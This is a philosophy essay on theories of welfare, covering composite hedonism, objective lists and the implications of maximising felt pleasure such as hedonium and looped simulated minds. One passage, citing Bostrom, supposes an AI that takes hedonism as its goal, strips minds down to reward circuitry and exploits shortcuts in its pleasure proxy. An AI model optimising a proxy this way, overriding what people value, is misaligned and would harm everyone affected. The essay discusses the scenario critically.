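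We can also ask whether failure is bad in itself or is only a lack of success. An engineer spends thirty years on a bridge that collapses the week after she dies. Her life may seem to have gone worse than if she had spent those years just as happily on nothing in particular. Mathison argues that some instances of "anti-achievement" are bad in themselves. But the collapse may only have deprived her of an achievement and left the rest of her life as good as it was.

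Desire theorists face a similar choice. Heathwood (2022), in *Ill-Being for Desire Satisfactionists*, asks what is bad for us if getting what we want is good for us. The usual answer is not getting what we want. Mathison thinks desire theorists should instead say that it is getting what we are averse to. A man who would like to win the lottery isn't harmed every week he loses, but a man who dreads going blind is harmed if he does.

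Suffering is hard to leave off any list of what ultimately matters. *Less than Zero?* (2022) argues that any adequate theory has to recognise certain experiences as bad in themselves, not merely as missing goods. A theory could do this without counting pleasure as good in itself. Mathison mentions one on which satisfied desires are good for us and suffering is bad for us. He finds it unlikely, because he thinks being badly off must have something to do with being well off. But the two can be connected without being opposites, just as a splinter of glass can ruin a meal without being the opposite of the flavour that makes a meal good.

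## Can welfare be a composite, and is that still hedonism?

Kagan's deceived businessman dies happy, wrongly believing that his family loves him. Many people think his life went worse than he supposed, but few would say that his happiness did him no good. To respect both judgements, a theory of welfare has to count felt pleasure and something else. Some composite theories rank pleasures by kind, some weight each pleasure according to what the person takes pleasure in, and some add goods such as knowledge and friendship.

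Suppose one man gets 100 units of pleasure over his life, after subtracting his suffering, all of it from false beliefs about his family and friends. Another man gets 70 units from family and friends who really do love him. Under literal hedonism, a person's welfare, *W*, equals his net pleasure, *P*, so the deceived man has the better life by 100 to 70.

### Higher pleasures

Bentham thought that push-pin, a game similar to tiddlywinks (Hurka, *Value Theory*), is as good as poetry if it gives as much pleasure. Mill disagreed because he thought that some kinds of pleasure are better than others, and that we find out which by asking "competent judges", people who know both kinds. If they prefer poetry even when push-pin gives them more pleasure, poetry is the higher pleasure.

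The simplest way to write this down is to multiply each kind of pleasure by a number for its quality, so that welfare is *W* = *q*₁*P*₁ + *q*₂*P*₂ + … If poetry has a quality of 2 and push-pin a quality of 1, then 60 units of pleasure from poetry are worth 120, more than 100 units from push-pin. Mill also said that competent judges would not give up some higher pleasures for any amount of a lower one they could enjoy. A fixed multiplier can represent this preference only if there is a limit to how much anyone can enjoy push-pin, since otherwise enough push-pin would always outweigh the poetry.

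Sumner (1992), in *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure*, quotes Mill's argument that the quality of a pleasure is no harder to measure than its quantity. Only people who have felt two pains can tell which is sharper, so we depend on competent judges for quantity as well as quality.

But we can ask the judges why they prefer poetry. If they find it more pleasant, it has a greater quantity of pleasure and needs no multiplier. If they have some other reason, something besides pleasantness makes poetry better. Mill might have minded this less than Bentham would. Sumner suggests that the utilitarians valued welfare above all, and cared about pleasure because they thought welfare consists in happiness and happiness in pleasure. Someone who reasons this way can revise their account of happiness without changing their mind about what ultimately matters.

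Mill's ranking still makes welfare depend entirely on experience. Kagan distinguishes theories that limit welfare to pleasure and pain, theories that include other mental states, and theories that also include facts outside the mind. Mill moves at most from the first kind to the second, which doesn't change the comparison between the deceived man and the other man. If the pleasures of love and friendship count double, the deceived man's 100 units become 200 and the other man's 70 become 140, so the deceived life still counts as better.

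### Weighting pleasure by its object

To change that verdict, a theory has to consider whether the things people enjoy are real. Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism does this. Berkovski (2012), in *The Possibility of Modified Hedonism*, gives a simple version of the rule. A pleasure in something real adds its full intensity to a person's welfare, and a pleasure in something unreal adds only a fraction, *n*, of its intensity:

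*W* = *P*(true) + *n* × *P*(false)

If *n* is 0.5, the deceived man's welfare is 50 and the undeceived man's is 70. At 0.7 they are equally well off, and above 0.7 the deceived man is better off again. According to *A Hedonic Subjectivism* (Pallies, 2025), Feldman proposes a much steeper discount, with true pleasures ten times as good as false ones. That would leave the deceived man with 10.

The result also depends on how much of the pleasure rests on a falsehood, since a man whose family deceives him can still enjoy his dinner. If false pleasure counts for half, his welfare is 100 minus 50 times the false share of his pleasure, so he is worse off than the other man only if that share is above 60%.

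It is often hard to say what someone is taking pleasure in. Berkovski imagines enjoying what seems to be a delicious cheesecake, then learning that it was made of chicken, which he can't stand. His later disgust can't reduce the pleasure he already felt. A defender of the rule can agree, because the rule changes how much the pleasure contributed to his welfare, not the pleasure itself. The defender can also say that Berkovski was enjoying the taste, which was real. The case is different for a tennis fan who is thrilled to shake hands with a lookalike he mistakes for Roger Federer. He doesn't care how the handshake feels, and the event he is pleased about never happened.

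The same discount is much less plausible for suffering. If a woman hallucinates an intruder and is terrified, it would be odd to count her terror as only half as bad because nobody was there. A truth-adjusting hedonist can apply the discount only to pleasures, but then she has to explain why truth matters so much more to the value of joy than to the badness of fear.

Feldman also describes a desert-adjusted hedonism, on which a pleasure is worth more if its object deserves to be enjoyed. Berkovski finds a similar idea in Aristotle and puts it as a formula, which multiplies the intensity of a pleasure by a number that is above 1 for a good activity, between 0 and 1 for a trivial one, and negative for a bad one. If the number for torturing cats is −2, someone who gets 10 units of pleasure from it loses 20 units of welfare, so the more he enjoys it, the worse off he is.

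This seems to confuse what is good for the torturer with what he deserves. Truth is more plausibly part of welfare, because the deceived man himself seems to have missed something.

Sumner sets conditions instead of weights. On his theory, a person's happiness counts as welfare only if she is well informed about her life and has examined her own values critically. The second condition is meant to exclude cases such as an indoctrinated soldier who is content with his lot. Berkovski objects that a theory of this form doesn't determine how well off people are when they fail the conditions. We learn that the deceived man's welfare is not simply 100, but not whether it is 90 or 10. To work that out, we would have to adjust his pleasure by some amount, which requires a weight.

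### Adding other goods

An objective list theory adds other goods to pleasure. Parfit gave these theories their name in 1984. The simplest formula is a sum, with a term for each of the goods listed in *The Elements of Well-Being*:

*W* = *P* + knowledge + friendship + achievement + autonomy

If knowing the truth about his family is worth 40 to the undeceived man, and we ignore the other goods, his welfare is 110, against 100 for the deceived man. If that knowledge were worth less than 30, the deceived man would have higher welfare.

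Fanciullo's *Reviving Hedonism* (2020) calls a theory "pluralistic" if it recognises several kinds of thing that are good for us, and "hybrid" if how good something is for us depends partly on a further property it has. An objective list is pluralistic, while truth-adjusted hedonism is hybrid because pleasure is the only thing on its list but truth affects how much a pleasure is worth. The two formulas differ most clearly for someone who knows the truth and takes no pleasure in anything. Adding gives him 40 units for his knowledge, while weighting gives him nothing because he has no pleasure to weight.

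### Enjoying what is worthwhile

Parfit also raised the possibility that pleasure and the other goods on the list have little or no value when they occur separately. On this view, welfare consists of enjoying things worth enjoying. Robert Adams later described welfare as the enjoyment of the excellent, and Kagan (2009) explores a similar theory in *Well-being as enjoying the good*. How much someone benefits could then depend on how much pleasure she feels, how valuable the thing she enjoys is, and how fully she has it.

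The obvious formula multiplies pleasure by the value of its object, so that *W* = *P* × *G*. If a loving family has a value of 1 and an imaginary one has a value of 0, the undeceived man's welfare is 70 and the deceived man's is zero, which is harsh given his decades of happiness. The formula also implies that a warm bath adds nothing to a tired person's welfare unless warm baths have value apart from being pleasant.

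G. E. Moore's idea of an "organic unity" allows something less extreme. Moore held that the value of a whole need not equal the sum of the values of its parts. A beautiful painting that nobody ever sees may be worth little, and so may a moment's awareness of nothing in particular, yet seeing the painting and enjoying it may be very valuable. We can represent this by adding a bonus for the combination:

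*W* = *P* + *K* + *B*

Here *K* is the value of knowledge by itself, and *B* is a bonus that a person receives only if he enjoys what he knows about. If *K* is 10 and *B* is 30, the undeceived man's welfare is 70 + 10 + 30 = 110, as on the objective list. But someone who had the same knowledge and enjoyed nothing would have 10 units instead of the 40 he would have on the objective list.

Berkovski points out that people mean two things by an organic unity. On one reading, each part keeps its own value and the whole adds or subtracts value. On the other, the value of a part changes with the whole it belongs to. He compares a man who enjoys torturing cats with a generous man who enjoys giving to charity. If the torturer's enjoyment keeps its own value, he could become better off than the generous man by torturing often enough. If enjoyment loses its value when its object is cruelty, no amount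 of torture would make him as well off as the generous man.

### Does a weighted theory still count as hedonism?

Moore thought that Mill had abandoned hedonism without noticing. He argued that if one of two equally intense pleasures is better, whatever makes it better must be good or bad independently of pleasure. The same charge applies to Feldman. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Pleasure and the Good Life* sets out his reply that everything with basic value on his theories is still a pleasure or a pain. On his view, truth affects how much good a pleasure does but never benefits anybody by itself.

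Berkovski sides with Moore. His argument, applied to truth, runs roughly as follows.

1. Two people can feel exactly the same pleasure when only one of them is deceived.
2. On a truth-adjusted theory, the deceived person is then worse off.
3. This can't be because reality gives the other person more pleasure, since they feel the same amount.
4. So whether the things they enjoy are real affects their welfare in its own right, and the theory has a second source of value.

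Feldman can reject the first step. He treats pleasure as an attitude towards some state of affairs, and suggests that we could count the state of affairs as part of the pleasure. The two people would then have different pleasures, because only one of the pleasures would contain a loving family. Berkovski compares this to redefining "desk" to mean a desk together with the phone on top of it. We could talk that way, but we would learn nothing new about desks. Even if pleasures do contain their objects, we still have to explain why real objects should count for more than unreal ones, and we can't answer that they are more pleasant.

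Berkovski does defend Feldman against another objection, that a pleasure's value can depend only on its internal nature, so outside facts can't alter it. He answers that the weighting applies to what a pleasure contributes to a life, and a life spent writing books is different in itself from a life spent in a simulation of writing them. One could also give up the objector's assumption and say that pleasure has terminal value but not intrinsic value in the strict sense. Hurka thinks the choice of definition matters little, because whatever we can say about value using the strict definition of "intrinsic" we can also say using a looser one.

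Berkovski concludes that modified hedonism is indistinguishable from anti-hedonism, and that the remaining disagreement between Feldman and Aristotle, who said that pleasure is only one good among several, is merely verbal. This goes too far. Aristotle held that a virtuous person always enjoys acting well, so the two theories have little chance to disagree about virtue. But people often know things that give them no pleasure. A truth-adjusting hedonist has to say that such knowledge does not in itself make their lives better, while someone who counts knowledge as a separate good says that it does.

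So a weighted theory keeps one hedonist claim, that nothing benefits a person unless she enjoys something, and gives up another, that people who feel equally good are equally well off. Most people who reject hedonism because of deceived lives object to the second claim, which Feldman gives up. Fanciullo seems to recognise that weighting gives up part of hedonism. He defends an "objective hedonism" that weights each enjoyment by the worth of its object, but says only his other theory, which gives the objects of enjoyment no weight, is entirely faithful to the principle that enjoyment is the good.

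### Pallies's hedonic subjectivism

Pallies has recently proposed a theory that gives pleasure a central role but doesn't claim to be hedonism. He accepts that pleasure is good for us in itself, but adds that if someone is disposed to take pleasure in a thing, that thing is also good for her, apart from the goodness of the pleasure. Things she is disposed to take displeasure in are bad for her in the same way. To take pleasure in something, in his sense, is to have a pleasant experience that represents it. If solar flares put a man in a good mood through a strange chain of causes, he would not be taking pleasure in solar flares.

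His main example is three violinists who play at a party. Newbie doesn't expect anyone to listen and would be delighted if they did. Diva takes an attentive audience for granted and would hate to be ignored. Paycheck only wants her fee. They are all so absorbed in playing that they never find out whether anyone listened.

Pallies thinks that an attentive audience is very good for Newbie and makes little difference to Diva, while an inattentive one is very bad for Diva and makes little difference to Newbie. Neither kind of audience matters to Paycheck. Newbie and Diva both prefer to have an audience, so a theory based only on their preferences can't explain why their potential gains and losses differ so much. Pallies explains the difference by saying that Newbie is disposed to take pleasure in being heard and Diva to take displeasure in being ignored.

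On Pallies's view, friendship may become good for a person because she enjoys it, which reverses the idea that pleasure is only a signal of other goods. He allows that some things, perhaps including knowledge and achievement, are good for people whatever they feel about them.

On this theory, the undeceived man is better off. Pallies gives no figures, but suppose each real thing a person enjoys benefits him as much as the pleasure he takes in it. The undeceived man then gets 70 units from his pleasure and 70 from the family and friends who please him, for a total of 140. The deceived man gets 100 from his pleasure and nothing from people who don't love him. Counting false pleasures at half gives 70 to 50, which is the same ratio as 140 to 100, so in this case the two theories differ only in their units.

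Pallies sees that his theory and Feldman's truth-adjusted hedonism might always agree about how well off people are. He thinks they would still disagree about what is good for people, since on Feldman's theory only the pleasure is good for them, while on his own the loving family is too. That difference matters for explaining welfare, but it wouldn't matter to someone who only wanted to know which lives to bring about. The theories probably don't always agree, though. Newbie never learns that the guests are listening. If she wasn't already enjoying the thought that they were, a hedonist has no pleasure to give extra weight to, whereas for Pallies her disposition to enjoy it is enough for her to benefit.

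Hedonic subjectivism inherits some familiar problems from desire theories. A man might take pleasure in counting blades of grass, in the thought that a stranger he once met on a train is in good health, or in the prospect of drinking petrol that he believes is gin. Pallies replies that he can exclude trivial, remote or ill-informed pleasures just as a desire theorist can exclude such desires, though he would rather not. But if he doesn't exclude them, he has to accept that the stranger's good health benefits the man even if the man never hears of her again.

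### Are the lists and weights arbitrary?

A critic may suspect that composite accounts just add a clause for each counterexample, such as one about truth to handle a deceived life and one about autonomy to handle a happy slave. Berkovski asks for an explanation of why all the ingredients of a theory belong together. Without that explanation, he says, we may suspect that only one ingredient really contributes to welfare. He argues that Aristotle could supply an explanation, because friends, wealth and power are on Aristotle's list mainly as means to excellence of the soul, and perhaps of the body.

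Hurka agrees that unity is an advantage in a theory of value when other things are equal, but he thinks it can't justify leaving out something that seems clearly valuable. He also finds more unity among the usual goods than critics expect. In knowledge, a person's mind matches the world, and in achievement, the world comes to match a goal in her mind. The experience machine would deprive her of both kinds of match, which helps explain why life in it seems to lack more than one thing.

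We can also test whether something belongs on a list. Berkovski imagines Silvio, who develops cancer shortly before he dies in a car accident. The tumours cause no symptoms and he never learns about them. They make him less healthy, but he doesn't seem any worse off, so health looks like a means to other goods. If we change the example so that his wife secretly despises him, many people say he is worse off. The test relies on intuition, but it can rule out items a theorist wanted to include.

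The weights are harder to defend than the lists. In the example of the two men, someone who can't say whether false pleasures count for 0.6 or 0.8 of their intensity can't say who is better off. Literal hedonists have to choose weights too. They have to decide how to weigh a short, intense pleasure against a long, mild one, and Hurka notes that some also count a pain as worse than an equally intense pleasure is good and give extra weight to the most intense pains.

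An uncertain weight doesn't make every comparison uncertain. Suppose we are confident only that false pleasures count for between 0.3 and 0.9 of their intensity. If the deceived man has 100 units of false pleasure, his welfare is between 30 and 90. He is worse off than anyone with more than 90 units of true pleasure and better off than anyone with fewer than 30, but we can't rank him against people in between. Many people would find this more believable than an exact answer.

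### Weights estimated from people's choices

Economists have tried to estimate weights by asking people to choose between imaginary options. For *Beyond Happiness and Satisfaction* (2014), Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues gave such choices to about 4,600 Americans. They first collected 136 possible aspects of well-being from works of philosophy, psychology and economics. For choices about the respondent's own life, they used 113 of these, including health, freedom from pain, social status and a sense of meaning.

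Each person made 11 such choices. The options differed on two, three, four or six aspects, which the computer picked at random, and the differences would last four years. One option might offer somewhat better health and the other a much stronger sense of purpose, with everything else equal. People said which option they preferred and how strongly. The economists then worked out how much each aspect shifted the answers on average.

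In the working-paper version (Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues, 2012), the top aspect was "the overall well-being of you and your family", with a weight of 0.46. Moving a large advantage in that aspect from one option to the other shifted the average answer by 46% of the scale. Next came the happiness of one's family, health, being a good person who lives by her own values (0.40), and the quality of family relationships. Financial security, mental health, security about the future, freedom of choice and a meaningful life (0.32) completed the top ten. Life satisfaction came eleventh.

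Measures closer to felt pleasure ranked lower. "How much of the time you feel happy" came 31st and "how happy you feel" came 39th, with weights between 0.25 and 0.28. Freedom from pain came 49th, at 0.24. When people voted on imaginary national policies that would affect everyone, freedom of choice came first.

These results suggest that most people's preferences are for a composite, but they don't give us the weights for a theory of welfare. A hedonist can say that people value health and money because they lead to pleasure, and that respondents couldn't really imagine having better health while feeling no better. Some aspects overlap, and the top two include other people's welfare. High social status ranked near the bottom despite a lot of evidence that people care about it, and the economists suspect that respondents reported the preferences they would like to have.

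The method also measures only small changes to the lives people already lead. On these figures, becoming "much" more moral is worth about 1.7 times as much as having "much" less pain. That may be a sensible answer from people who aren't in much pain, but there is no reason to expect it from someone in severe pain. Benjamin and colleagues accept this limit and recommend measuring the weights again as circumstances change. They also pooled everyone's answers to keep the survey short, so the weights are averages that may fit few individuals.

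### Goods that leave a person cold

Crisp's joyless novelist is a problem for any theory that simply adds knowledge and achievement to pleasure. A list theorist can say that she lacks an important good, pleasure, but must still claim that each new discovery makes her better off even though she doesn't enjoy it.

Pallies argues that approving of something isn't enough to make it good for you if you don't enjoy it. In Pallies's example, Eva's parents brought her up to think that a park is a better place to walk than a city street. As an adult she values her walks to work through the park and believes they are good for her, but she gets no pleasure from them or from the thought of them. If she gradually stopped valuing the walks and forgot that she ever had, she wouldn't seem to have lost anything.

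The example is persuasive partly because Eva adopted her parents' opinion without thinking about it. Suppose instead that a man has worked on a garden for thirty years and then falls into a long depression. He feels nothing when he looks at the garden, but he still cares whether it survives and gets up every morning to water it. In his case, it is less obvious that the garden's survival doesn't benefit him. Pallies could say that the man is still disposed to enjoy his garden and that the depression is blocking this disposition. But the longer the depression lasts, the harder it becomes to tell a blocked disposition from one he has lost.

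Hurka mentions that Freud refused painkillers at the end of his life so that he could think clearly. Perhaps he enjoyed his thoughts enough to make up for the pain. If he didn't, a theory that counts goods only when we enjoy them implies that his clear mind did him no good. A list theorist can say that thinking clearly may still have been worth the pain. The organic-unity formula handles both Freud and the novelist fairly well, because it gives knowledge a little value by itself and much more when a person enjoys it.

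### Simple animals

A mouse asleep in a warm nest has no achievements and knows nothing of importance. This causes no special difficulty for an objective list theory, because the terms in the sum other than pleasure are zero and the mouse's welfare equals its net pleasure.

Theories that count only wholes have more trouble. If welfare is the enjoyment of excellent things, the mouse benefits from its nest only if warmth is excellent. If the enjoyment must also involve a belief that its object is good, neither the mouse nor a newborn baby could have any welfare. Sumner's condition that people must have examined their own values raises the same problem. He could limit the condition to creatures that can meet it, but he would then need to explain why happiness counts for less in a creature that can reflect but doesn't than in one that can't.

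Some philosophers imagine the opposite creature, one that makes plans and believes that some things matter but never feels pleasure or suffering. Literal hedonism implies that nothing could be good or bad for it. A desire theorist would probably say that it is worse off when its plans fail. Anyone who thinks that both this creature and the mouse have welfare has to count feelings and aims as separate ingredients of welfare, and the two are hard to measure in a common unit.

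A composite account should not place the same requirements on suffering as it does on pleasure. A theory might reasonably give little weight to a mouse's enjoyment of sugar because sugar isn't excellent, but the mouse's lack of views about what is happening to it would not be a good reason to ignore its agony in a trap.

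## What would maximising felt pleasure produce?

A literal hedonist need not want to maximise anything. But suppose she thinks only felt pleasure makes the world better, and tries to maximise total pleasure minus suffering. Then she has no reason to care who feels the pleasure or how many beings share it.

The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart imagined a creature like an oyster. In the version Kraut (2024) discusses, the oyster feels no pain and only the mildest pleasure. What Kraut calls "McTaggart's thesis" is the claim that, if the oyster lives long enough, it will have more well-being than even the best human life of normal length. If the best human life contains 1,000 units of pleasure a year for 90 years, and the oyster gets one unit a year, the oyster overtakes the human after 90,000 years. Its lack of friends, plans and memories worth having does not lower its total.

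### Pleasure per unit of resources

Time and energy are limited, so a maximiser has to be efficient. If she has *R* units of energy and gets *h* units of pleasure from each, the total pleasure is *R* × *h*. Once she has gathered all the energy she can, she can increase the total only by raising *h*, so she then optimises for felt pleasure per unit of resources.

In *Are pain and pleasure equally energy-efficient?*, Shulman (2012) introduced the word "hedonium" for computing hardware that produces the most pleasure per unit of energy. He points out that the Sun gives off far more energy than life on Earth uses, and that very efficient computers could run copies of animal nervous systems on much less energy than the animals need. Programmers could then remove any part of the copies that wasn't needed for pleasure. If a civilisation spread across the galaxy and devoted even a modest share of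 its resources to hedonium, all human and animal life on Earth would be a negligible part of the total.

The same reasoning applies to suffering. Shulman calls hardware that produces the most pain per unit of energy "dolorium", and expects a joule to produce about as much pain as pleasure. The worst human pains may be stronger than the best human pleasures, but he thinks this is because a deadly injury reduces an animal's expected offspring by more than a single mating increases them. Engineers would not need to copy that imbalance. Simon Knutsson objects that Shulman ignores the cost of designing and making the hardware, and that hardware for pain may be easier to make. A maximiser should worry about this, because on her view a unit of dolorium cancels a unit of hedonium.

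In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2014) describes how an artificial intelligence might pursue hedonism as its final goal. It would fill the universe with euphoric digital minds, leaving out every mental faculty that euphoria doesn't require, possibly including memory, sensory perception, language and the ability to plan. The system might simulate only the brain's reward circuitry, look up the answers to common calculations instead of repeating them, or make many minds share most of their machinery.

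Bostrom adds that the system would use any shortcut that preserved pleasure as the system defined it. A mistake in that definition could be disastrous even by hedonist standards. Berridge's work on rats suggests that some reward circuits produce wanting without liking, so a universe full of simulated reward circuitry might contain much craving and no enjoyment. Any measure of felt pleasure is itself a proxy, and a maximiser would optimise that proxy as hard as it could.

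Someone maximising felt pleasure would also have to decide how to measure its duration. The Global Priorities Institute's *Mind and Value Research Agenda* asks whether the length of an experience should be measured by the clock or by how long it seems to last. Suppose a computer runs a blissful minute a thousand times faster than a brain would. It produces a thousand times as much pleasure per second if apparent time counts, but no more if clock time counts.

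### Happy lives and moments of pleasure

*Why I Hope (Certain) Hedonic Utilitarians Don't Control the Long-term Future*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that pleasure is currently a good proxy for happy lives. Everything we know of that feels pleasure also has a life, in that it lasts through time, remembers things and tries to get what it wants. So anyone who wants more pleasure in the world has to improve such creatures' lives or create more of them. With advanced enough technology, we could create pleasure without creating lives, and pleasure would then be a very bad proxy.

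The essay's main example is a marriage proposal. A computer simulates a man's state of mind just before he proposes, then his experience of hearing his girlfriend say yes, and then starts again. If the loop lasts a minute, it can run almost 1.6 million times in the time needed to simulate three years of courtship. The courtship would have its own pleasures, but few of its minutes would be as happy as that one. The man never marries, and the girlfriend doesn't exist. He is just as nervous each time the loop starts, and a literal hedonist should count his joy in full every time.

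Other familiar features of a life could disappear too. The most efficient minds might never change their beliefs or make a plan. They might have no location, or not be minds in any ordinary sense. In the essay's hypothetical example, the best way to fill the universe with pleasure is to simulate, over and over, one excited butterfly sipping nectar from a marigold. The essay's anonymous writer would not want such a universe.

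People who find a future of simulated minds attractive usually imagine those minds enjoying each other's company. But simulating company takes more computation, which the essay illustrates with the online game *World of Warcraft*. If 100 players are all in different places, each needs one link to the game's server, which makes 100 links. According to the essay, if they all meet, every pair of players also needs a link. That adds 100 × 99 ÷ 2 = 4,950 links, for a total of 5,050. With 1,000 players there would be 499,500 pairs. Simulated people would not be connected in exactly this way, but each would need some internal picture of the others. People simulated alone, like Robinson Crusoe, would only have to picture trees and rocks, so they might take much less computation to run.

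These numbers overstate the resources friendship needs, because people don't need to know everyone. If each of the 100 has five friends, there are only 250 pairs, and the resources needed per person stay the same however large the population grows. Still, a maximiser would use resources on friendship only if it produced enough pleasure. Suppose a solitary mind needs one unit of resources and feels 10 units of pleasure, while having friends doubles the resources needed and raises the pleasure to 15. With 100 units of resources, she can make 100 solitary minds with a total of 1,000 units of pleasure, or 50 minds with friends and a total of 750. She should make the solitary minds, although each of them is less happy. And if she can set a mind's happiness to whatever she likes, the solitary minds might not be any less happy.

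None of this proves that the most efficient pleasure would be solitary or repetitive. The essay claims that it would be remarkably lucky if such pleasure came in anything like a human life, since evolution did not optimise us for feeling pleasure. Yet writers about the distant future continually speak of lives. Bostrom's earlier paper "Astronomical Waste" moves between maximising the number of worthwhile lives and maximising total well-being as though they were the same aim. The essay suggests that such writers have either overlooked the difference or care about lives for their own sake.

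Preference utilitarians have a similar problem. Someone could create beings with one easily satisfied preference and no wish to go on existing, then switch each one off as soon as it got what it wanted.

### The counterfactual test

Someone might answer that these scenarios will never happen. The essay replies with a test of what a person fundamentally values.

1. Imagine that the most efficient way to produce pleasure involves nothing like a happy life.
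2. Ask whether we should still maximise pleasure in that case.
3. If you think we shouldn't, pleasure is not what fundamentally matters to you.
4. This is so even if pleasure and happy lives will in fact always go together.

The essay compares pleasure with gross domestic product (GDP), which tends to rise with people's welfare. Suppose a politician says that GDP is what ultimately matters, but admits he wouldn't want to raise it if doing so made everyone miserable. He can't defend his view by showing that raising GDP never makes everyone miserable, because he has already revealed that he cares about something else and uses GDP to track it.

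The test is good, but it shows less than the essay claims. Someone who values both pleasure and happy lives for their own sakes would also refuse to replace every life with looped butterflies, so refusing shows only that pleasure isn't all a person values. The politician's case is different because hardly anyone would care about GDP once it stopped doing any good, but many people would be glad of a stranger's pleasure even if it led to nothing else.

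We can also fail the test for reasons unrelated to whether pleasure is all that matters. If making hedonium means dismantling the Earth, we may object because we don't want to die or because we think killing is wrong. We can set these reasons aside by imagining two otherwise empty galaxies that no one will ever visit. One contains billions of people leading long, happy lives, and the other contains slightly more pleasure in the form of looped butterflies. Someone who prefers the galaxy of people, and is confident that the butterflies feel more pleasure, values something besides total pleasure.

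### Accepting the conclusion

A hedonist can pass the test by saying that we should make the butterflies. This reply is consistent, and it holds whatever the most efficient pleasure turns out to be like. The essay calls it conceivable but "pretty absurd". Utilitarians are used to that complaint, and they often regard their departures from common opinion as improvements. For instance, they would let one person die to save five, when other people would rather avoid responsibility for the death. They may likewise come to see an attachment to happy lives as a habit that served well when lives were the only source of pleasure.

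But a hedonist who accepts the conclusion must be willing to recommend the butterflies, and can no longer argue for her view by describing a future full of friends, artists and explorers.

Perhaps we find hedonium unattractive only because we picture it badly. Carlsmith, who is not a hedonist, thinks it foolish to sneer at optimal pleasure. He says people imagine a rat twitching on a heroin drip, but the pleasure would seem to anyone who could feel it like "something roaring with life and laughter and victory and love". According to Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review* of Bostrom's later book *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom similarly defends wireheading, which means producing pleasure by acting directly on the brain. He argues that it disgusts us because the nearest things we have to it, such as drugs and pornography, are shallow, and that a good version wouldn't be.

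This is a fair criticism of anyone who rejects hedonium because it sounds squalid. The rats that pressed levers to stimulate their own brains may not have enjoyed it, so they are a poor guide to what the greatest pleasure would be like. And the man in the looped proposal experiences one of the best moments of his life.

However, Carlsmith's description fits the most *intense* pleasure better than the most *efficient*. Suppose a sublime experience contains 1,000 units of pleasure and uses 500 units of resources, while the butterfly's contains three units of pleasure and uses one unit of resources. The sublime experience gives two units of pleasure per unit of resources and the butterfly's gives three, so a maximiser would make butterflies. If feeling victorious or in love requires resource-intensive mental processes, she would leave those feelings out unless they added more pleasure than the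 same resources could produce elsewhere.

Which kind she should make depends on how pleasure increases with the size of a mind. One hedonist who commented on the essay expects pleasure to grow faster than computing power. If doubling a mind's computing power quadruples its pleasure, a single mind with 100 units of computing power feels 10,000 units of pleasure, while 100 minds with one unit each feel only 100 in total. A few enormous minds would then be best, and the commenter imagines them connected to one another and capable of immensely rich experiences. If a mind needs four times the computing power to feel twice the pleasure, the single large mind feels only 10 units, and the 100 tiny ones are better.

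The commenter's prediction is empirical, and nobody knows how to settle it. Even if it is correct, the rich minds would exist because they produced pleasure efficiently. A hedonist who would be dismayed to learn that tiny minds produced it more efficiently has failed the counterfactual test.

Even intense pleasure might not be all a person wants. Another commenter had learned to enter the *jhanas*, deep meditative states that can include intense physical pleasure. After about ten minutes the pleasure became boring, though no less intense, and he felt like doing something less pleasant instead. He concluded that he doesn't always want to maximise his pleasure, even when doing so has no downside. A hedonist could reply that boredom is itself unpleasant, so the experience as a whole had become worse, and that the designers of hedonium would leave boredom out. But if the commenter is right that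 he was giving up the more pleasant state, his choice is a small, real-life version of refusing the experience machine.

### Does pleasure need a mind like ours?

Hedonists can also guess that the most efficient way to produce pleasure would be to create beings with something like a life. Perhaps only conscious beings can feel pleasure, and a conscious being must be aware of itself as lasting through time, or must have beliefs, desires and plans. If so, a maximiser would have to create beings with that self-awareness or those mental states.

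There is little evidence about whether pleasure needs a mind. *illusionists should try to build hedonium*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that nobody has built or designed hedonium. Most philosophers think that mice feel pleasure, and mice plan little, if at all. On an attitudinal theory, a feeling is a pleasure only if someone wants it, but a mind could meet that condition just by wanting its present sensation to continue while it lasts. So even if pleasure does need some kind of mind, the mind that could produce it with the fewest resources may have little in common with a human one.

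Carlsmith mentions David Pearce, a defender of hedonism who thinks ordinary digital computers can't be conscious because they can't bind many separate events into one experience. If Pearce is right, the looped proposal won't work on those computers. Carlsmith answers that engineers might eventually do something just as strange with living tissue, and that this would be no better.

The essay's counterfactual test is meant to make all these bets irrelevant. If you hope that pleasure turns out to require a life, you could, in its view, simply say that lives matter. You would then get the future you want whatever scientists discover about consciousness.

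One answer is that the link between pleasure and lives might be necessary rather than a matter of luck. Water necessarily contains hydrogen, although chemists had to discover this, and it may similarly be impossible for anything to feel pleasure without having something like a life. The test would then be about what we should do in an impossible situation, and our reactions to impossible situations may not be reliable. But we can still learn something about our motives from them. A believer who thinks that God necessarily commands only what is good can sensibly ask whether he would obey a command to be cruel. Similarly, a hedonist who thinks that solitary moments of pleasure are impossible, and is relieved about it, needs to explain why he is relieved if pleasure is all that ultimately matters.

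It would be simpler for her to say that pleasure counts only when it belongs to a life. But the essay notes that she would then have to explain why, and the explanation might be that something about lives other than pleasure is valuable.

She might also question the aim of maximising the total. A philosopher who commented on the essay distinguishes the view that happiness matters fundamentally from the view that individuals matter fundamentally and happiness matters because it is good for them. On the second view, a hedonist could want everyone who exists to have as much pleasure as possible, but see no reason to create trillions of new beings to raise the total. She would still be a hedonist about welfare, and she would avoid filling the universe with butterflies. But this doesn't protect the other things we value in our own lives, since each of us might still get the most pleasure by living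 like the man in the loop.

### Moral uncertainty

The same philosopher, who does not accept hedonism, thinks there is little to fear from actual hedonists. He doubts they would replace rich and happy lives with hedonium, because they know they might be wrong. The commenter who hopes for enormous minds agrees. He says he would think for a long time before turning the universe into any kind of hedonium, and that even if he were certain of hedonism, he wouldn't impose a future that the people working with him rejected.

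This is partly a prediction about how hedonists would behave, and the essay's writer accepted in reply that it is an open question how many people would try to follow hedonism's strangest recommendations. The prediction doesn't bear on whether hedonism is true.

Uncertainty also doesn't automatically favour restraint. Suppose someone is 60% confident in hedonism and 40% confident in a rival theory on which hedonium is worthless. She scores the best possible future as 1 on each theory and weights the scores by her confidence. Turning everything into hedonium scores 0.6. Now suppose she could set aside one galaxy out of 100 billion for happy lives and turn the rest into hedonium. The score on hedonism would barely fall. If one galaxy is enough to achieve 90% of the best possible score on the rival theory, the compromise scores much higher, at about 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96.

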